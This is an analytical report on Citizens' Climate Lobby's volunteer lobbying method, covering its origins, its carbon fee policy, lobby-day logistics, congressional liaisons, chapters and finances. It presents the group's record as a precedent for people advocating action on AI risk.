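# Citizens' Climate Lobby's volunteer lobbying model as a precedent for AI advocacy

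## What Citizens' Climate Lobby is and where its method came from

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) is an American nonprofit organisation that trains volunteers to lobby Congress for laws against climate change. The volunteers meet their own senators and representatives, return to the same offices year after year, and travel to Washington in the hundreds for scheduled lobby days on which everyone makes the same requests. Marshall Saunders, a real estate broker from Coronado, California, founded the group in 2007. People who want Congress to act on the risks of advanced AI have a practical reason to study CCL, because they too are asking legislators to deal with a technical danger whose worst effects lie ahead, and they face industries with far more money to spend on lobbying. CCL's record provides nearly two decades of evidence on how far unpaid constituents can get in that position. It includes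 a long campaign that failed and a law the volunteers had asked for, which was signed on 3 December 2026.

### The RESULTS pattern

Saunders learned to lobby as a volunteer for RESULTS, a group that lobbies against hunger and poverty. He went to his first meeting on Capitol Hill in 1994 and, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's biography of him, was terrified as he tried to remember what he was supposed to say. He stayed with RESULTS for more than a decade and led one of its local groups. In 2006 he saw the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and began giving talks on how people could reduce their own carbon footprints, but he came to think these personal choices were trivial compared with federal subsidies for fossil fuel companies.

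At one of these talks, in a San Diego retirement home, a woman asked what the audience should do. Saunders replied that thousands of ordinary people should lobby Congress with one message "in a relentless, unstoppable, yet friendly and respectful way". She asked why he didn't do that. In *History and hope from CCL's founder*, a 2017 talk to volunteers, Saunders recalled that thirteen people had come and that two elderly women "trapped" him into promising a workshop. Twenty-nine people attended the three-hour workshop and had formed three local groups by the end, and Citizens' Climate Lobby dates its founding to 6 October 2007.

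Saunders drew on RESULTS when he set up CCL. Sam Daley-Harris, who had started RESULTS in 1980, began coaching him three months before the launch, according to the Aspen Institute. Saunders adopted its central idea, that ordinary people can lobby well if someone trains them, and its local groups, which CCL calls chapters, where volunteers practise. He also set up a monthly call for all the groups with a guest speaker. The call of 3 January 2009 was the fifteenth in a row, so the first must have taken place within weeks of the founding.

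CCL also adopted RESULTS's practice of working with newspapers. In 1987, RESULTS volunteers persuaded editorial writers from 28 American papers to join conference calls with Muhammad Yunus, the Bangladeshi pioneer of small loans to the poor, 19 years before he won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the Aspen Institute, CCL volunteers in the United States and Canada placed more than 1,500 letters and opinion pieces in 2013 and held 709 meetings with legislators or their staff.

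Saunders started without a policy to lobby for, and admitted in 2017 that he "hadn't thought that far ahead". The volunteers tried one policy after another and ended up with cap and trade with offsets, in which the government limits total emissions, companies trade permits to emit, and some buy credits for cuts made elsewhere. Six or seven of them took this to Representative Bob Filner but couldn't explain it when he asked. They left him a video, which Saunders doubted he ever watched.

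By late 2008 there were seven groups, a couple of them shaky. Tom Stokes, a veteran climate campaigner, then invited Saunders to a congressional briefing on a different policy, where the NASA climate scientist James Hansen was on the panel. Columbia University's *Citizen's Climate Lobby*, from Hansen's institute, gives a matching account. Stokes was the speaker on the January 2009 call, and from then on CCL lobbied for carbon fee and dividend. The meeting with Filner explains much of the policy's appeal, since amateur lobbyists need a request they can explain.

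### Carbon fee and dividend

The policy is a charge, rising every year, on coal, oil and gas as they enter the economy at the mine, well or port. The government pays all the revenue back to households in equal shares. Companies pass the charge on in their prices, so anything that takes a lot of fossil fuel to make or run costs more. CCL's early proposal started at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and rose by $10 a year.

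Some round numbers, chosen for illustration, show what this does to a family. Suppose the average household is responsible for 40 tons a year, counting its own fuel and the fuel burned to make what it buys. At $15 a ton it pays $600 a year in higher prices, and since all the money comes back in equal shares, every household's dividend is $600. A family responsible for only 25 tons pays $375 and comes out $225 ahead. One responsible for 60 tons pays $900 and loses $300. In general

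net gain = fee × (average tons − own tons).

In the fifth year the fee is $55 a ton. If nobody has changed their habits, the 25-ton family is $825 ahead and the 60-ton family is $1,100 behind. Both have an incentive to cut emissions, because each saves $55 for every ton it cuts, while its dividend, which depends on the whole country's emissions, hardly changes. As national emissions fall, each dollar of fee raises less revenue, so the dividend does not grow as fast as the fee. The full proposal added a charge at the border on goods from countries without a carbon price, to protect American manufacturers.

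### Five levers, seven values

CCL sorts what its volunteers do into five activities, which Citizens' Climate Lobby calls its "levers of political will":

- Lobbying Congress: regular meetings with a member of Congress or the member's staff, in Washington or by video.
- Media relations: letters to the editor, opinion pieces and contact with local journalists, on the theory that congressional offices follow their local press.
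- Grassroots outreach: talks, film screenings, hikes and tables at farmers' markets.
- Grasstops engagement: recruiting mayors, business owners, clergy, tribal leaders and other locally prominent people to contact Congress themselves.
- Chapter development: keeping the local group going, welcoming newcomers and training them.

Only the first is lobbying in the ordinary sense. The next three are meant to change what a legislator hears from home, so that acting on climate looks "safe, smart and popular", in the words of Citizens' Climate Lobby's *What We Do*. CCL assumes that many legislators would act if they thought their voters would let them, and that a modest number of organised constituents can persuade them that voters would.

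Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Our Mission* also lists seven core values: relationships, being nonpartisan, personal power, optimism, diversity, focus and integrity. Most of these could apply to any charity, but the first two limit how CCL's people can act. Under "relationships", CCL grants that protest has its place but commits its own people to appreciation, gratitude and respect, and to building consensus. Being nonpartisan means treating every official as a potential ally, including those who have voted against every climate bill put before them.

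### Size, money and legal form

CCL has several hundred chapters, but its own counts disagree on the exact number. It has claimed more than 500 on its home page, more than 450 in *Take Action this Election Season*, and more than 350 in its listing on Idealist, a volunteering site. The most useful figure for the number of people involved is the "more than 20,000 active volunteers" in EarthX's *Ricky Bradley*, a 2026 conference biography of the executive director. CCL has also claimed nearly 200,000 supporters and participants worldwide, a much looser category.

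The paid staff is tiny by comparison. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Team* listed 24 people in the second half of 2025. The staff had been larger before January of that year, when CCL abolished all its regional director posts and eight of the directors, who had supported the chapters, left. CCL explained in *CCL's restructuring* that it had to cut spending to a level its income could sustain.

Two legal bodies share this staff for tax reasons. Citizens' Climate Lobby is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. Citizens' Climate Education is a 501(c)(3) charity. Donors can deduct gifts to it, but the law restricts how much it may lobby, so it concentrates on training and public education.

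Most of the money goes through the charity, Citizens' Climate Education. It took in $4,875,406 in 2025, including $300,014 from a one-off pandemic tax credit with interest, and spent $3,501,507, according to its *Financial Statements, December 31, 2025 and 2024* (2026). The lobbying body, Citizens' Climate Lobby, took in $848,711 and spent $707,606 that year, according to its own *Financial Statements, December 31, 2025 and 2024* (2026). Together they spent about $4.2 million, a quarter less than the year before, and the lobbying body accounted for about a sixth of that spending.

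That body's accounts for 2025 show $2,194 spent on "lobbying", $96,685 on conferences and meetings, and $450,244 on staff. Some of that staff time is itself lobbying, but the proportions are consistent with a group whose main expense is preparing other people to lobby. Its budget for 2026 is $776,599. Individual donors provided an average of 90% of its funding over 2023 and 2024, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Financials and Annual Report*.

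### How a bill becomes law

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Other members can cosponsor it. Cosponsorship has no legal force, but it publicly shows a member's support, so it is a natural request (an "ask", in lobbyists' language) for a volunteer to make. The bill then goes to a committee, which may amend it in a session called a markup and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills die in committee. To become law, the rest must pass both chambers in identical words and get the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends must start again.

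CCL times its requests to these stages. Early in 2024, a Senate committee was about to mark up the PROVE IT Act, a bill to have the Department of Energy measure the carbon emitted in making certain goods. Volunteers made 194 calls to senators on the committee. CCL's *Policy Milestones* credits the calls with two new cosponsors, though the senators may have had other reasons to sign on. The committee approved the bill a week later.

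In the Senate, a minority can also keep debate going indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so an ordinary bill needs support from both, and a lobby with allies in only one party will seldom see its bills pass. The Senate passed the 2026 permitting law by 62 votes to 33, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby (2026).

Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster by letting the Senate pass measures on taxes and spending by simple majority, so a party that controls Congress can use it without any votes from the other side. Rhodium Group's *Senate Reconciliation Bill Keeps Cuts to Clean Energy* reported that Vice President J.D. Vance broke a 50–50 tie in July 2025 to pass such a bill, which cut tax credits for clean energy. A carbon fee could pass this way because it raises revenue, but most changes to permitting rules could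 not.

### What CCL has asked for

In Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Past Progress* the group describes itself as having campaigned exclusively for carbon pricing until 2022. The record is untidier. Saunders's volunteers spent their first fifteen months on other things, and by 2020 CCL had secondary requests running beside the carbon fee. Still, the change in 2022 was real. Citizens' Climate Lobby explained at the time that it had picked some of its new subjects because the next Congress was likely to work on them, and some because they would help it build relationships across the parties. The main requests, by date:

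- 2007–2008: a scheme called "fee and tariffs", then the right of states to set stricter tailpipe rules, then local building codes, then cap and trade with offsets.
- January 2009: carbon fee and dividend, which remained the main request until 2022. Bills based on it reached Congress in late 2018.
- December 2020: Congress passed three of CCL's "supporting asks" in a larger package, as the group announced in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Three of CCL's lobbying asks pass Congress, will become law* (2020).
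- December 2022: four policy areas, namely carbon pricing, healthy forests, building electrification and efficiency, and faster permits for clean energy. Carbon pricing was first "on purpose", the then executive director, Madeleine Para, said in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *CCL rolls out expanded policy agenda at December virtual conference* (2022).
- June 2024: the PROVE IT Act and permitting reform as primary asks at the summer lobby day, with two forestry bills as secondary ones.
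- 2025: defence of the clean energy measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate spending law of 2022.
- 2026: three broad goals (reduce emissions, remove climate pollution, protect people), with carbon pricing now one of four examples in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Our Policy Commitments*. The requests to Congress included money for the Forest Service and permitting reform. CCL endorsed the permitting bill on 2 October, and the president signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

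## How the lobby days work

CCL holds its biggest lobby day each summer, at the end of a short conference in Washington. On Tuesday 28 July 2026, more than 750 volunteers held over 400 meetings with congressional offices, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *750+ grassroots volunteers visit Capitol Hill in support of climate action* (2026). Preparation had begun in April. Much of it was scheduling, because the volunteers had to get to the right meetings on time, preferably with the people who represent them.

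### Registration and the choice of asks

Anyone may sign up, with or without experience. When registration opened in April, Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing* (2026) also invited teenagers aged 13 and older to an information session with their parents. The deadline is strict because CCL needs to know where people live before it can build teams. In 2024, CCL's *Preparing For CCL Summer Conference and Lobby Day* set the deadline three weeks before the June lobby day. People who registered later could attend the conference but got no meetings.

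Volunteers' requests depend on what Congress is working on. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Call Congress Day* lists three for July 2026: finish a bipartisan permitting package, advance the Fix Our Forests Act (a bill to reduce wildfire risk on federal land), and fully fund the Forest Service for 2027. A year earlier, Congress had just passed a bill cutting the clean energy measures CCL had spent months defending. Jennifer Tyler, CCL's head of government affairs, told volunteers they shouldn't "just let this bill go", according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing* (2025). Volunteers asked congressional offices to fix the way the government was carrying out the tax credits, fund clean energy programmes and take up permitting reform.

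### Booking the meetings

The liaison, the volunteer who is Citizens' Climate Lobby's (CCL) standing contact with a congressional office, usually books the meeting. CCL's *Scheduling A Meeting With Congress* sets out the steps. Six weeks or more before the event, CCL emails the liaison to confirm who will book the meeting. Three to five weeks ahead, the liaison sends a request of under 150 words to one person, normally the member's scheduler, naming the constituents who will attend and the aide who handles energy. Some offices don't answer until the week of the event. After three unanswered follow-ups, CCL suggests calling to say that the email may have gone to spam. Liaisons record each step in an online log so that staff can focus on helping those who are stuck.

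CCL's sample emails for November 2025 came in two versions. The one for Democratic offices introduced CCL as a "climate advocacy group", while the one for Republican offices described it as a nonprofit "advocating for affordable, reliable, clean energy" and used the word "climate" only in the organisation's name. The wildfire request went to Democrats in both chambers and to Republican senators, but not to House Republicans.

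Many bookings arrive late. Six days before the July 2025 lobby day, CCL had scheduled 357 meetings, and it eventually held 402. For 2026, CCL's *Appointment Setting Log* asked volunteers to enter their appointments by 20 July, eight days before the lobby day.

### Teams and training

Software then sorts volunteers into teams. As CCL described it in 2024, the software matches people to meetings by home district and availability, giving priority to constituents and liaisons. CCL aims for no more than four to six people in a meeting and expects each volunteer to attend two or three. The July 2026 totals fit these targets, since 750 people attending two and a half meetings each would fill 1,875 places, or between four and five per meeting. Some districts have more constituents taking part than the office can seat, while others have too few or none, and volunteers from elsewhere fill the gaps.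 In 2024 volunteers learned their schedules six days beforehand, and each team's leader then had to get a group of near-strangers together to plan.

Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) requires everyone who lobbies with it to take its basic training first, online or at the conference, according to its *Lobby Meeting Toolkit*. There were also two online sessions in July 2026, which CCL New Mexico recommended even to members staying at home.

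The main preparation took place on the Monday, at a Washington hotel. From the programme in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The CCL Summer Conference & Lobby Day*, a first-timer could get three and a half hours of direct instruction:

- 30 minutes on the asks and where Congress stood
- 60 minutes of exercises in listening and finding common ground
- 30 minutes on presenting permitting reform to different kinds of Democrat and Republican
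- 15 minutes of logistics
- 75 minutes for beginners on how a meeting runs and who does what in it

Speakers and policy sessions took up the rest of the day, and teams had the evening free to plan. The asks got just half an hour, but a volunteer has only a few to explain.

### Who is in the room

Meetings ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on the Tuesday. CCL tells its volunteers that about 75–80% of lobby meetings are with staff, partly because members get called away for votes and other business. If that held in July 2026, volunteers met a senator or representative in roughly 80 to 100 of the 400 meetings.

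The aides vary greatly in rank. A legislative director runs an office's policy work, while a legislative correspondent is a junior employee who mostly answers mail. CCL argues that the right aide can be more useful than the member, because the aide knows the subject and has more time for detail. This is reasonable, but the request then reaches the member second-hand, if at all. CCL also warns that Hill staff change jobs often. Visitors to a congressional office commonly get half an hour or less, so a team with three requests has at most ten minutes for each.

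### Calls from home and reports afterwards

Volunteers who stay at home call Congress. On 27 July 2026, the day before the meetings, CCL aimed for 2,500 calls. Callers followed a short script, telling the office that people from their town were about to visit and that these visitors spoke for many more. CCL warned callers that they would probably get voicemail, which a staffer would check later. The 2025 target was 3,000, and Winchester (2025), in *Weekly Briefing*, counted 2,019 calls over two days. Spread evenly over the 535 voting members of Congress, that is fewer than four calls each, so an office might easily miss the campaign unless its own district had an active chapter.

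The team files one set of minutes within 48 hours of each meeting, and files a report even if the meeting fell through. These notes may be worth more to CCL than the number of meetings. *What did CCL learn by lobbying Congress in 2019?* (Winchester, 2019) explains that CCL's legislative staff in Washington read the notes from all 528 of that summer's meetings and turned them into an annual analysis. The paid staff could not have held that many conversations in a day. Volunteers also follow up by phone, as they did in June 2024 on the PROVE IT Act, a carbon-measurement bill.

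### Turnout since 2019

| Round | Form | Volunteers | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | in person | about 1,500 | 528 |
| November 2019 | in person | over 800 | 480 |
| June 2023 | in person | 895 | 436 |
| June 2024 | in person | over 1,000 | 442 |
| July 2025 | in person | over 800 | 402 |
| November 2025 | virtual | over 870 at the online conference | over 300 |
| July 2026 | in person | over 750 | over 400 |

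These are all CCL's own counts, and many are rounded. The 2019 turnout comes from CCL's *1,500 climate advocates press Congress for price on carbon* (2019), the 2023 figures from its *Volunteer climate lobbyists hold 436 meetings in one busy day* (2023), and the 2024 figures from its *Weekly Briefing* (2024).

Summer turnout has halved since 2019, while meetings have fallen by about a quarter. Assuming one meeting per office, CCL used to meet with nearly every office in Congress in a day and now meets with about three in four. WHYY's *Climate lobbying group ramping up for Paris 2015* reported that volunteers met with about 500 offices in June 2014, so the 2019 level was not a one-year peak.

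The number of meetings has held up better than turnout because extra volunteers mostly make each meeting larger. In November 2016 nearly 300 volunteers met 350 offices, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby (2016). If each volunteer attended two or three meetings, that is about two people per meeting. On the same assumption, the 1,500 who came in June 2019 would have averaged seven per meeting. A smaller CCL can therefore still cover most of Congress, provided enough liaisons keep pressing schedulers for meetings. Turnout fell between 2024 and 2025, after CCL abolished its regional director posts. The directors had helped to build the teams, so losing them may have reduced turnout, though the summer event also moved from June to late July.

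### From two Capitol Hill days a year to one

CCL sent its volunteers to Capitol Hill twice a year from 2014 until 2019, and people still describe it as doing so. The November 2019 lobby day was the largest autumn one yet, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Senate Climate Caucus announces membership; Documentary series on CCL volunteers* (2019). Because of the pandemic, CCL moved its summer conference and lobbying online in June 2020. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Grassroots advocates join virtual climate conference & lobby effort* (2020) reported that at least 4,685 people tuned in and volunteers lobbied more than 400 offices. The conference was back in Washington by June 2022, but without a national lobby day. Local volunteers arranged their own meetings, by video or in person.

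The summer lobby day returned to Capitol Hill in June 2023, while the autumn one stayed online. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Climate Change Conferences* now lists an in-person conference each summer and a virtual one in November or December.

The virtual round is more loosely organized. In 2025 CCL chose the week of 17–21 November and left liaisons to schedule the meetings and tell their teams when to log on. CCL had more than 300 video meetings planned as the week began, according to its *Grassroots climate advocates hold 300+ virtual lobby meetings with congressional offices* (2025), and some of them fell in later weeks.

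Lobbying by video call saves volunteers the price of a flight, but Congress doesn't see a crowd. Tyler thinks the crowd matters. She said in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing* (2023) that during the June lobby days "every single chair in the Longworth cafeteria" seemed to hold a CCL volunteer, and that staffers often told her how impressed they were. This is weak evidence that the crowd changes anything, because she was urging volunteers to come to Washington at the time and staffers tend to be polite to lobbyists.

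CCL also runs smaller lobby days. Its right-of-centre members hold their own with Republican offices, which took place in Washington in March 2025. The April 2026 event was entirely online and aimed for about 30 offices, according to CCL's *Preparing for the 2026 CCL Conservative Conference & Lobby Day*. CCL can also add a day when a vote is near. On 5 November 2026 it announced that volunteers would be on Capitol Hill on Monday 9 November to press senators on the permitting bill. They went with partners from the advocacy group Dream.org, and the bill cleared its first procedural vote that evening.

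### What it costs, and who stays at home

Citizens' Climate Lobby's *The CCL June Conference is back!* (2022) listed tickets for the June 2022 conference at $129 early, $179 later and $30 for students and people on low incomes. Rooms at the conference hotel started at $299 a night plus tax, and attendees bought nearly all their own meals. An early ticket and two nights in an unshared room came to $727 before tax, food and travel. Four people sharing a room would have paid about $280 each, and a student spending two nights in a $40 hostel bed would have paid $110. In 2026 the training day and the lobby day fell on a Monday and a Tuesday, so most people with jobs also needed at least two days off.

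CCL offers some help with travel costs. Penn State told its students that in 2019 CCL had travel scholarships of $250 or $500 for conservatives and people of colour. In 2022 CCL again offered scholarships, one for conservatives and one under the heading of inclusion. Otherwise it mostly directed people who couldn't afford travel and lodging to local fundraising or to other volunteers' spare airline miles and hotel points.

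The people likely to be absent are those who can't take unpaid leave, those who care for someone at home, and those who live far from Washington and have little money. CCL did not break down its July 2026 turnout by income, age or race, so the size of the gap is unknown. Its choice of scholarships suggests that it has trouble attracting conservatives and people of colour. Turnout also varies by state. Vermont was due to send nine people, four of them students or recent graduates, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont climate advocates head to D.C* (2026). New Mexico, with about three times Vermont's population, sent five. Five people cannot fill the teams for New Mexico's two senators and three representatives, so an office there that wants to hear from its own voters may mostly meet visitors from other states.

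### Activity and effect

CCL's headline figures measure volunteer activity. A target of 400 meetings is useful for organising a lobby day, but a meeting that has no effect counts as much as one that wins a cosponsor. After the 480 meetings in November 2019, four more representatives, all Democrats, cosponsored the carbon fee bill.

In August 2025, Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing* (2025) told volunteers that Congress had "listened to us". One request at the July lobby day was that lawmakers reject White House guidance that might further restrict tax credits for wind and solar. About a week later, Politico reported that Republican senators, including Mike Rounds, Thom Tillis, Lisa Murkowski and John Curtis, were pressing the administration to back off. Chuck Grassley then joined Curtis in blocking several Treasury nominees over the same issue. CCL volunteers had met with all five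 senators' offices on 22 July.

The timing fits, but CCL had met with about three-quarters of Congress that day. Even if the meetings had made no difference and five senators had spoken up at random, there would have been roughly a one in four chance that CCL had just visited all five. These five were not random, either. Grassley's Iowa and Rounds's South Dakota get much of their electricity from wind, so both men had a reason to defend the credits whether or not CCL had met with them in July.

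## Liaisons and chapters between lobby days

Even an office that meets CCL at both national events each year spends perhaps an hour with it. For the rest of the year the relationship depends on the liaison, who writes to the office, asks for meetings and keeps track of what its staff have said. The chapter helps with letters in the local paper, invitations, and endorsements from people the member of Congress already trusts.

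### The liaison's job

A volunteer who wants to become a liaison takes CCL's basic training, then asks the chapter leader or state coordinator whether the congressional office already has one. They go through the job description together and, if both agree, the leader nominates the volunteer for the national roster. Chapters that share a district choose its liaison together, and leaders from across a state help choose the liaisons for its senators. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Becoming A CCL Liaison*, which sets out these steps, calls for good people skills and "an extended time commitment".

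The liaison books the lobby-day meeting, plans its agenda, works out which requests to make of that office and makes sure the minutes are submitted. Between meetings, the liaison occasionally sends the aide a short email when there is something the office can use. CCL thinks one person is unlikely to manage all this, so there are also backup liaisons, who often deal with the district office while the primary liaison deals with Washington. Other groups have similar posts, such as the one described in the United Church of Christ's *Liaison Responsibilities and Tips* (2025).

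Contact goes through one liaison so that an aide doesn't get twenty uncoordinated emails from the same chapter. If a volunteer wants to share a report with the office, the liaison judges whether the aide will want it. Long or irrelevant emails may lower CCL's standing with an office, according to its guide *Getting To Know Your Member of Congress*. In mass campaigns, such as when CCL wants Congress to hear from many people about a budget, every volunteer writes directly instead.

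Liaisons and chapters follow the congressional calendar. In early 2023, at the start of a new Congress, CCL told its chapters not to seek lobby meetings because offices didn't yet have their committee posts or a settled staff. CCL's *In-District Activities with Members of Congress* suggested a short hike, coffee and pastries at a volunteer's house, or a visit to a farm coping with extreme weather, and told volunteers not to push a bill during these activities. The Washington lobby day is in the summer, members are home in August, and the liaison books a video meeting in the autumn.

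The same guide cites a survey of congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises Congress on how to run its offices. 59% called meetings in the district effective for building relationships, compared with 42% for meetings in Washington. These figures support meeting in the district, although CCL's guide concludes that location doesn't matter. Chapters can also hold district meetings without paying for flights.

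CCL aims to have a liaison for every member of Congress, including the non-voting delegates, or about 540 offices. It reports having more than 700 liaisons but doesn't say how many offices they cover. If every covered office had a primary and a backup liaison, 700 people would cover 350 offices, or about two-thirds. The 700 figure may be out of date, since it appears on a page that still has instructions for liaisons to win support for a carbon fee bill that CCL stopped treating as its sole priority in 2022.

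Having a liaison doesn't guarantee access either. In Utah, where CCL volunteers also lobby the state legislature, they had liaisons to 57% of its Republicans and had met 20% of them face to face, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby.

### Notes, memory and trust

The note-taker at a meeting writes down the request and the response, the office's concerns and questions, any advice it gave on strategy, and which colleagues the member works well with. The note-taker puts impressions of the aide's mood in brackets to separate them from the aide's words. If there isn't time to write everything, Citizens' Climate Lobby's *How To Take Great Notes* advises volunteers to record what the aide said and skip what the volunteers said.

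These notes matter because aides leave. Slides from an old WWF lobby-day training put the average age of a House legislative assistant at 27. When an assistant leaves, the successor may not know what the office told CCL two years earlier. A liaison who has stayed can tell them, and a new liaison can read the notes.

Volunteers also log their other work, such as newspaper letters and chapter meetings, in an online system called the Action Tracker. It shows a chapter's activity to its own members and to state coordinators, but lobbying notes are more restricted. When Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL) wrote *Using the Action Tracker*, the system displayed only the date of a lobby meeting, and CCL planned to let the liaison and the person who filed the minutes see them. Liaisons are not allowed to tell volunteers in other districts what an office said. CCL doesn't tell reporters either, and it reminded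 chapters of this before the November 2025 meetings.

Secrecy lets an aide admit that their boss likes a bill but can't say so publicly yet. It also means outsiders can't check how these relationships develop, and most of the evidence is success stories that CCL chose to publish.

In Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Seeing both sides of lobbying*, Jennifer Tyler, who worked in Congress for seven years before joining CCL's staff, describes a June meeting from the congressional office's side. By then the office knew its local volunteers so well that they spent most of the meeting talking about local sports. They eventually discussed policy, and the office agreed to cosponsor the bill that was CCL's secondary request. A stranger would have spent that half-hour explaining who CCL was. But an office on such good terms with climate lobbyists may have been ready to cosponsor the bill anyway.

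### What the chapter adds

Chapters meet monthly, usually around a national call on the second Saturday. CCL sends out an action sheet with a sample agenda. The agenda in Citizens' Climate Lobby's *August Action Sheet* (2025) takes about 75 minutes, including 40 for the call. Members also share successes, rehearse a conversation with a sceptical stranger for five minutes, email Congress for five, and plan for ten. That month's emails were about funding for NASA, the Energy Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

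In August 2025, much of the planning was for members of Congress who were home for the recess. The sheet suggested going to a town hall and asking how the member would help get more clean energy built. It also suggested dropping off signed letters, local press clippings or home-baked goods at the district office, at a time the liaison would arrange.

Sometimes a member of Congress visits a chapter. In Fresno, California, a congressman came to an event in a volunteer's backyard, stayed for about an hour and talked to some 25 people. The host credited the liaison and two other volunteers, who had befriended the congressman's aide over several lobby meetings, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby.

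Chapters also write to newspapers, and a good letter focuses as much on the member of Congress as on the climate. In Eugene Weekly's *Carbon Dividends* (2019), a reader quoted Representative Peter DeFazio's promise to push for lower carbon emissions and told him he could keep it "right now" by supporting the carbon fee bill, which the letter cited by number. The writer may not have belonged to CCL, but the letter is a good example because any aide searching the local press for DeFazio's name would have found a specific request. It also helps to publish shortly before a vote. Before a Senate committee voted on the Fix Our Forests Act in 2025, volunteers placed letters and opinion pieces aimed at the senators with the deciding votes, according to Citizens' Climate's *2025 Year-End Fundraiser* (2025).

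Endorsements take longer. The chapter in Asheville, North Carolina, learned that its congressman was vice chair of the Small Brewers Caucus and set out to win over the city's breweries, starting with the smaller ones. The first few were the hardest, but the trade was close-knit and others began to follow. Eventually a brewer arranged for the congressman to spend an hour at a brewery with the volunteers and their endorsers, discussing how climate change was affecting the industry. Squire, in *Focusing your grasstops outreach effectively*, quotes the chapter's leader calling it "by far the best and longest" meeting they had had. The congressman was also the senior minority-party member of the Financial Services Committee, so the chapter turned next to banks and insurers.

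Such people can join lobby meetings without the training CCL requires of its own volunteers, because they speak for themselves. CCL suggests that those who can't attend record a two- or three-minute video. A local employer's support can reassure a member of Congress more than another visit from people the office already knows are worried about the climate.

### Training people and keeping them

Newcomers can join an online information session any Wednesday. The next step is a two-hour live workshop, held every quarter and before lobby days, where they rehearse a congressional meeting in small groups with a mentor, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Climate Advocate Lobby Training (Online)*. In January 2026 CCL added a longer volunteer training programme called BRIDGE, with only the first unit ready when it was announced (Citizens' Climate Lobby, 2026). Liaisons have their own calls twice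 a month and a private online forum, and interns learn to coach liaisons by phone and email when the liaisons are trying to book meetings.

CCL also tries to make volunteering enjoyable, because lobbying relationships meant to last ten years need volunteers who want to stay. In its August 2025 sheet, CCL told chapters to hold a party, partly to draw in people who were on the roster but never came to meetings. That December it sent volunteers a personal video of what they had done during the year, based on their Action Tracker records. CCL reported that its Las Vegas chapter watched the December call together, ate homemade snacks and hung handwritten hopes for 2026 on a miniature holiday tree.

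### Twelve years with one congressman

Teresa Welch was the liaison to a Democratic congressman whom her chapter lobbied for about 12 years. In Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Never say never*, she recalls that their meetings were cold at first, and that whenever volunteers raised carbon fee and dividend at a town hall, he said he would never support it.

He resisted it partly because he confused it with cap and trade, which he despised. Once the volunteers had explained the difference, he reluctantly agreed that theirs was better, but he still wouldn't back it. When they asked for his biggest concern, he named the effect on people with low incomes, so they researched it and came back with a page of data that delighted his aide. Then he raised another concern, and another after they had dealt with that one, which Welch compares to a game of whack-a-mole.

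Then CCL ran a training session on listening, and the volunteers realised that he had mentioned millionaires and billionaires at every meeting, whatever his stated objection. He could not accept a policy that sent the rich a dividend. The volunteers couldn't change the bill and no longer expected to change his mind about that provision, so they gave up on getting him to cosponsor it and tried to win his support for the rest of the bill.

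In 2021 he told one of his committees that the solution to climate change was a carbon fee and dividend, and that he would write his own bill with an income limit on the dividend. He left Congress without writing it. His aide told the chapter that he would support any form of carbon pricing included in the Inflation Reduction Act, but the act passed without a carbon fee.

Twelve years of work produced a public statement and a private promise, but no cosponsorship. The volunteer who tells the story doesn't name the congressman, so nobody can compare it with his version. Many Democrats moved towards stronger climate policy over the same years, and he might have moved with them. Still, the story is good evidence for the value of repeated contact. A single visit would have shown that he worried about the poor, but the volunteers could only learn what his objections had in common by meeting him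 repeatedly, and even then it took them years.

CCL's dealings with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, are better documented in outside sources. In 2020, when Curtis was in the House, CCL volunteers held an online town hall with him and three local mayors, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Utah congressman, local leaders discuss climate in virtual town hall*. Bill Baron, a carpenter, had established CCL in Utah ten years earlier, according to Weber State University's *Bill Baron*. In 2021, Curtis started a caucus for conservatives interested in climate policy. After he became a senator, CCL helped sponsor an evening event with him about climate change at a university in Orem, which KSL covered in *Utah Sen. Curtis frames climate change through faith and stewardship*. His office was also among those CCL met with in July 2025.

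CCL had therefore been in contact with Curtis for at least five years as his political career advanced. But Sierra's *John Curtis, a Utah Republican, Wants to Make Climate Change a Bipartisan* reported that he had campaigned on climate in 2020, so CCL may simply have found a willing member and stayed close to him.

### Where it breaks

Volunteers leave too. CCL says its liaisons "change frequently", which is one reason it doesn't set up an email address for each of them. A backup and a file of notes can preserve the facts, but a new liaison still has to earn the aide's trust. If the aide leaves in the same year as the old liaison, the new one has only the notes to build on.

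Training can't fix thin membership. Citizens' Climate Lobby described one North Dakota chapter that draws its members from across the state. In Leonberger Life's *What CCL Volunteers Did This Summer*, a Texas volunteer describes going alone to a meeting with one Texas congressman's office. He was only able to make a delivery to the office of his own representative, Beth Van Duyne. About 1,000 CCL volunteers were lobbying at the time, so a large national turnout doesn't guarantee a team for each office.

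Some congressional offices refuse to meet with volunteers. Broad's *CCL Envoys* describes a chapter leader in California whose representative had turned down every meeting request for almost three years. The chapter collected a large stack of letters from constituents and sent them to Envoys, CCL volunteers in Washington who hand-deliver such letters to congressional offices. This shows the office that voters care, but it gives the liaison no conversation to build on.

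An election can end a relationship that a chapter has spent years building with a member of Congress. CCL therefore encourages chapters to meet candidates over coffee before the vote, much as they would meet a member, according to its *Developing Relationships with Candidates*. The Action Tracker has no place for notes from these meetings, so volunteers have to keep their own in case the candidate wins.

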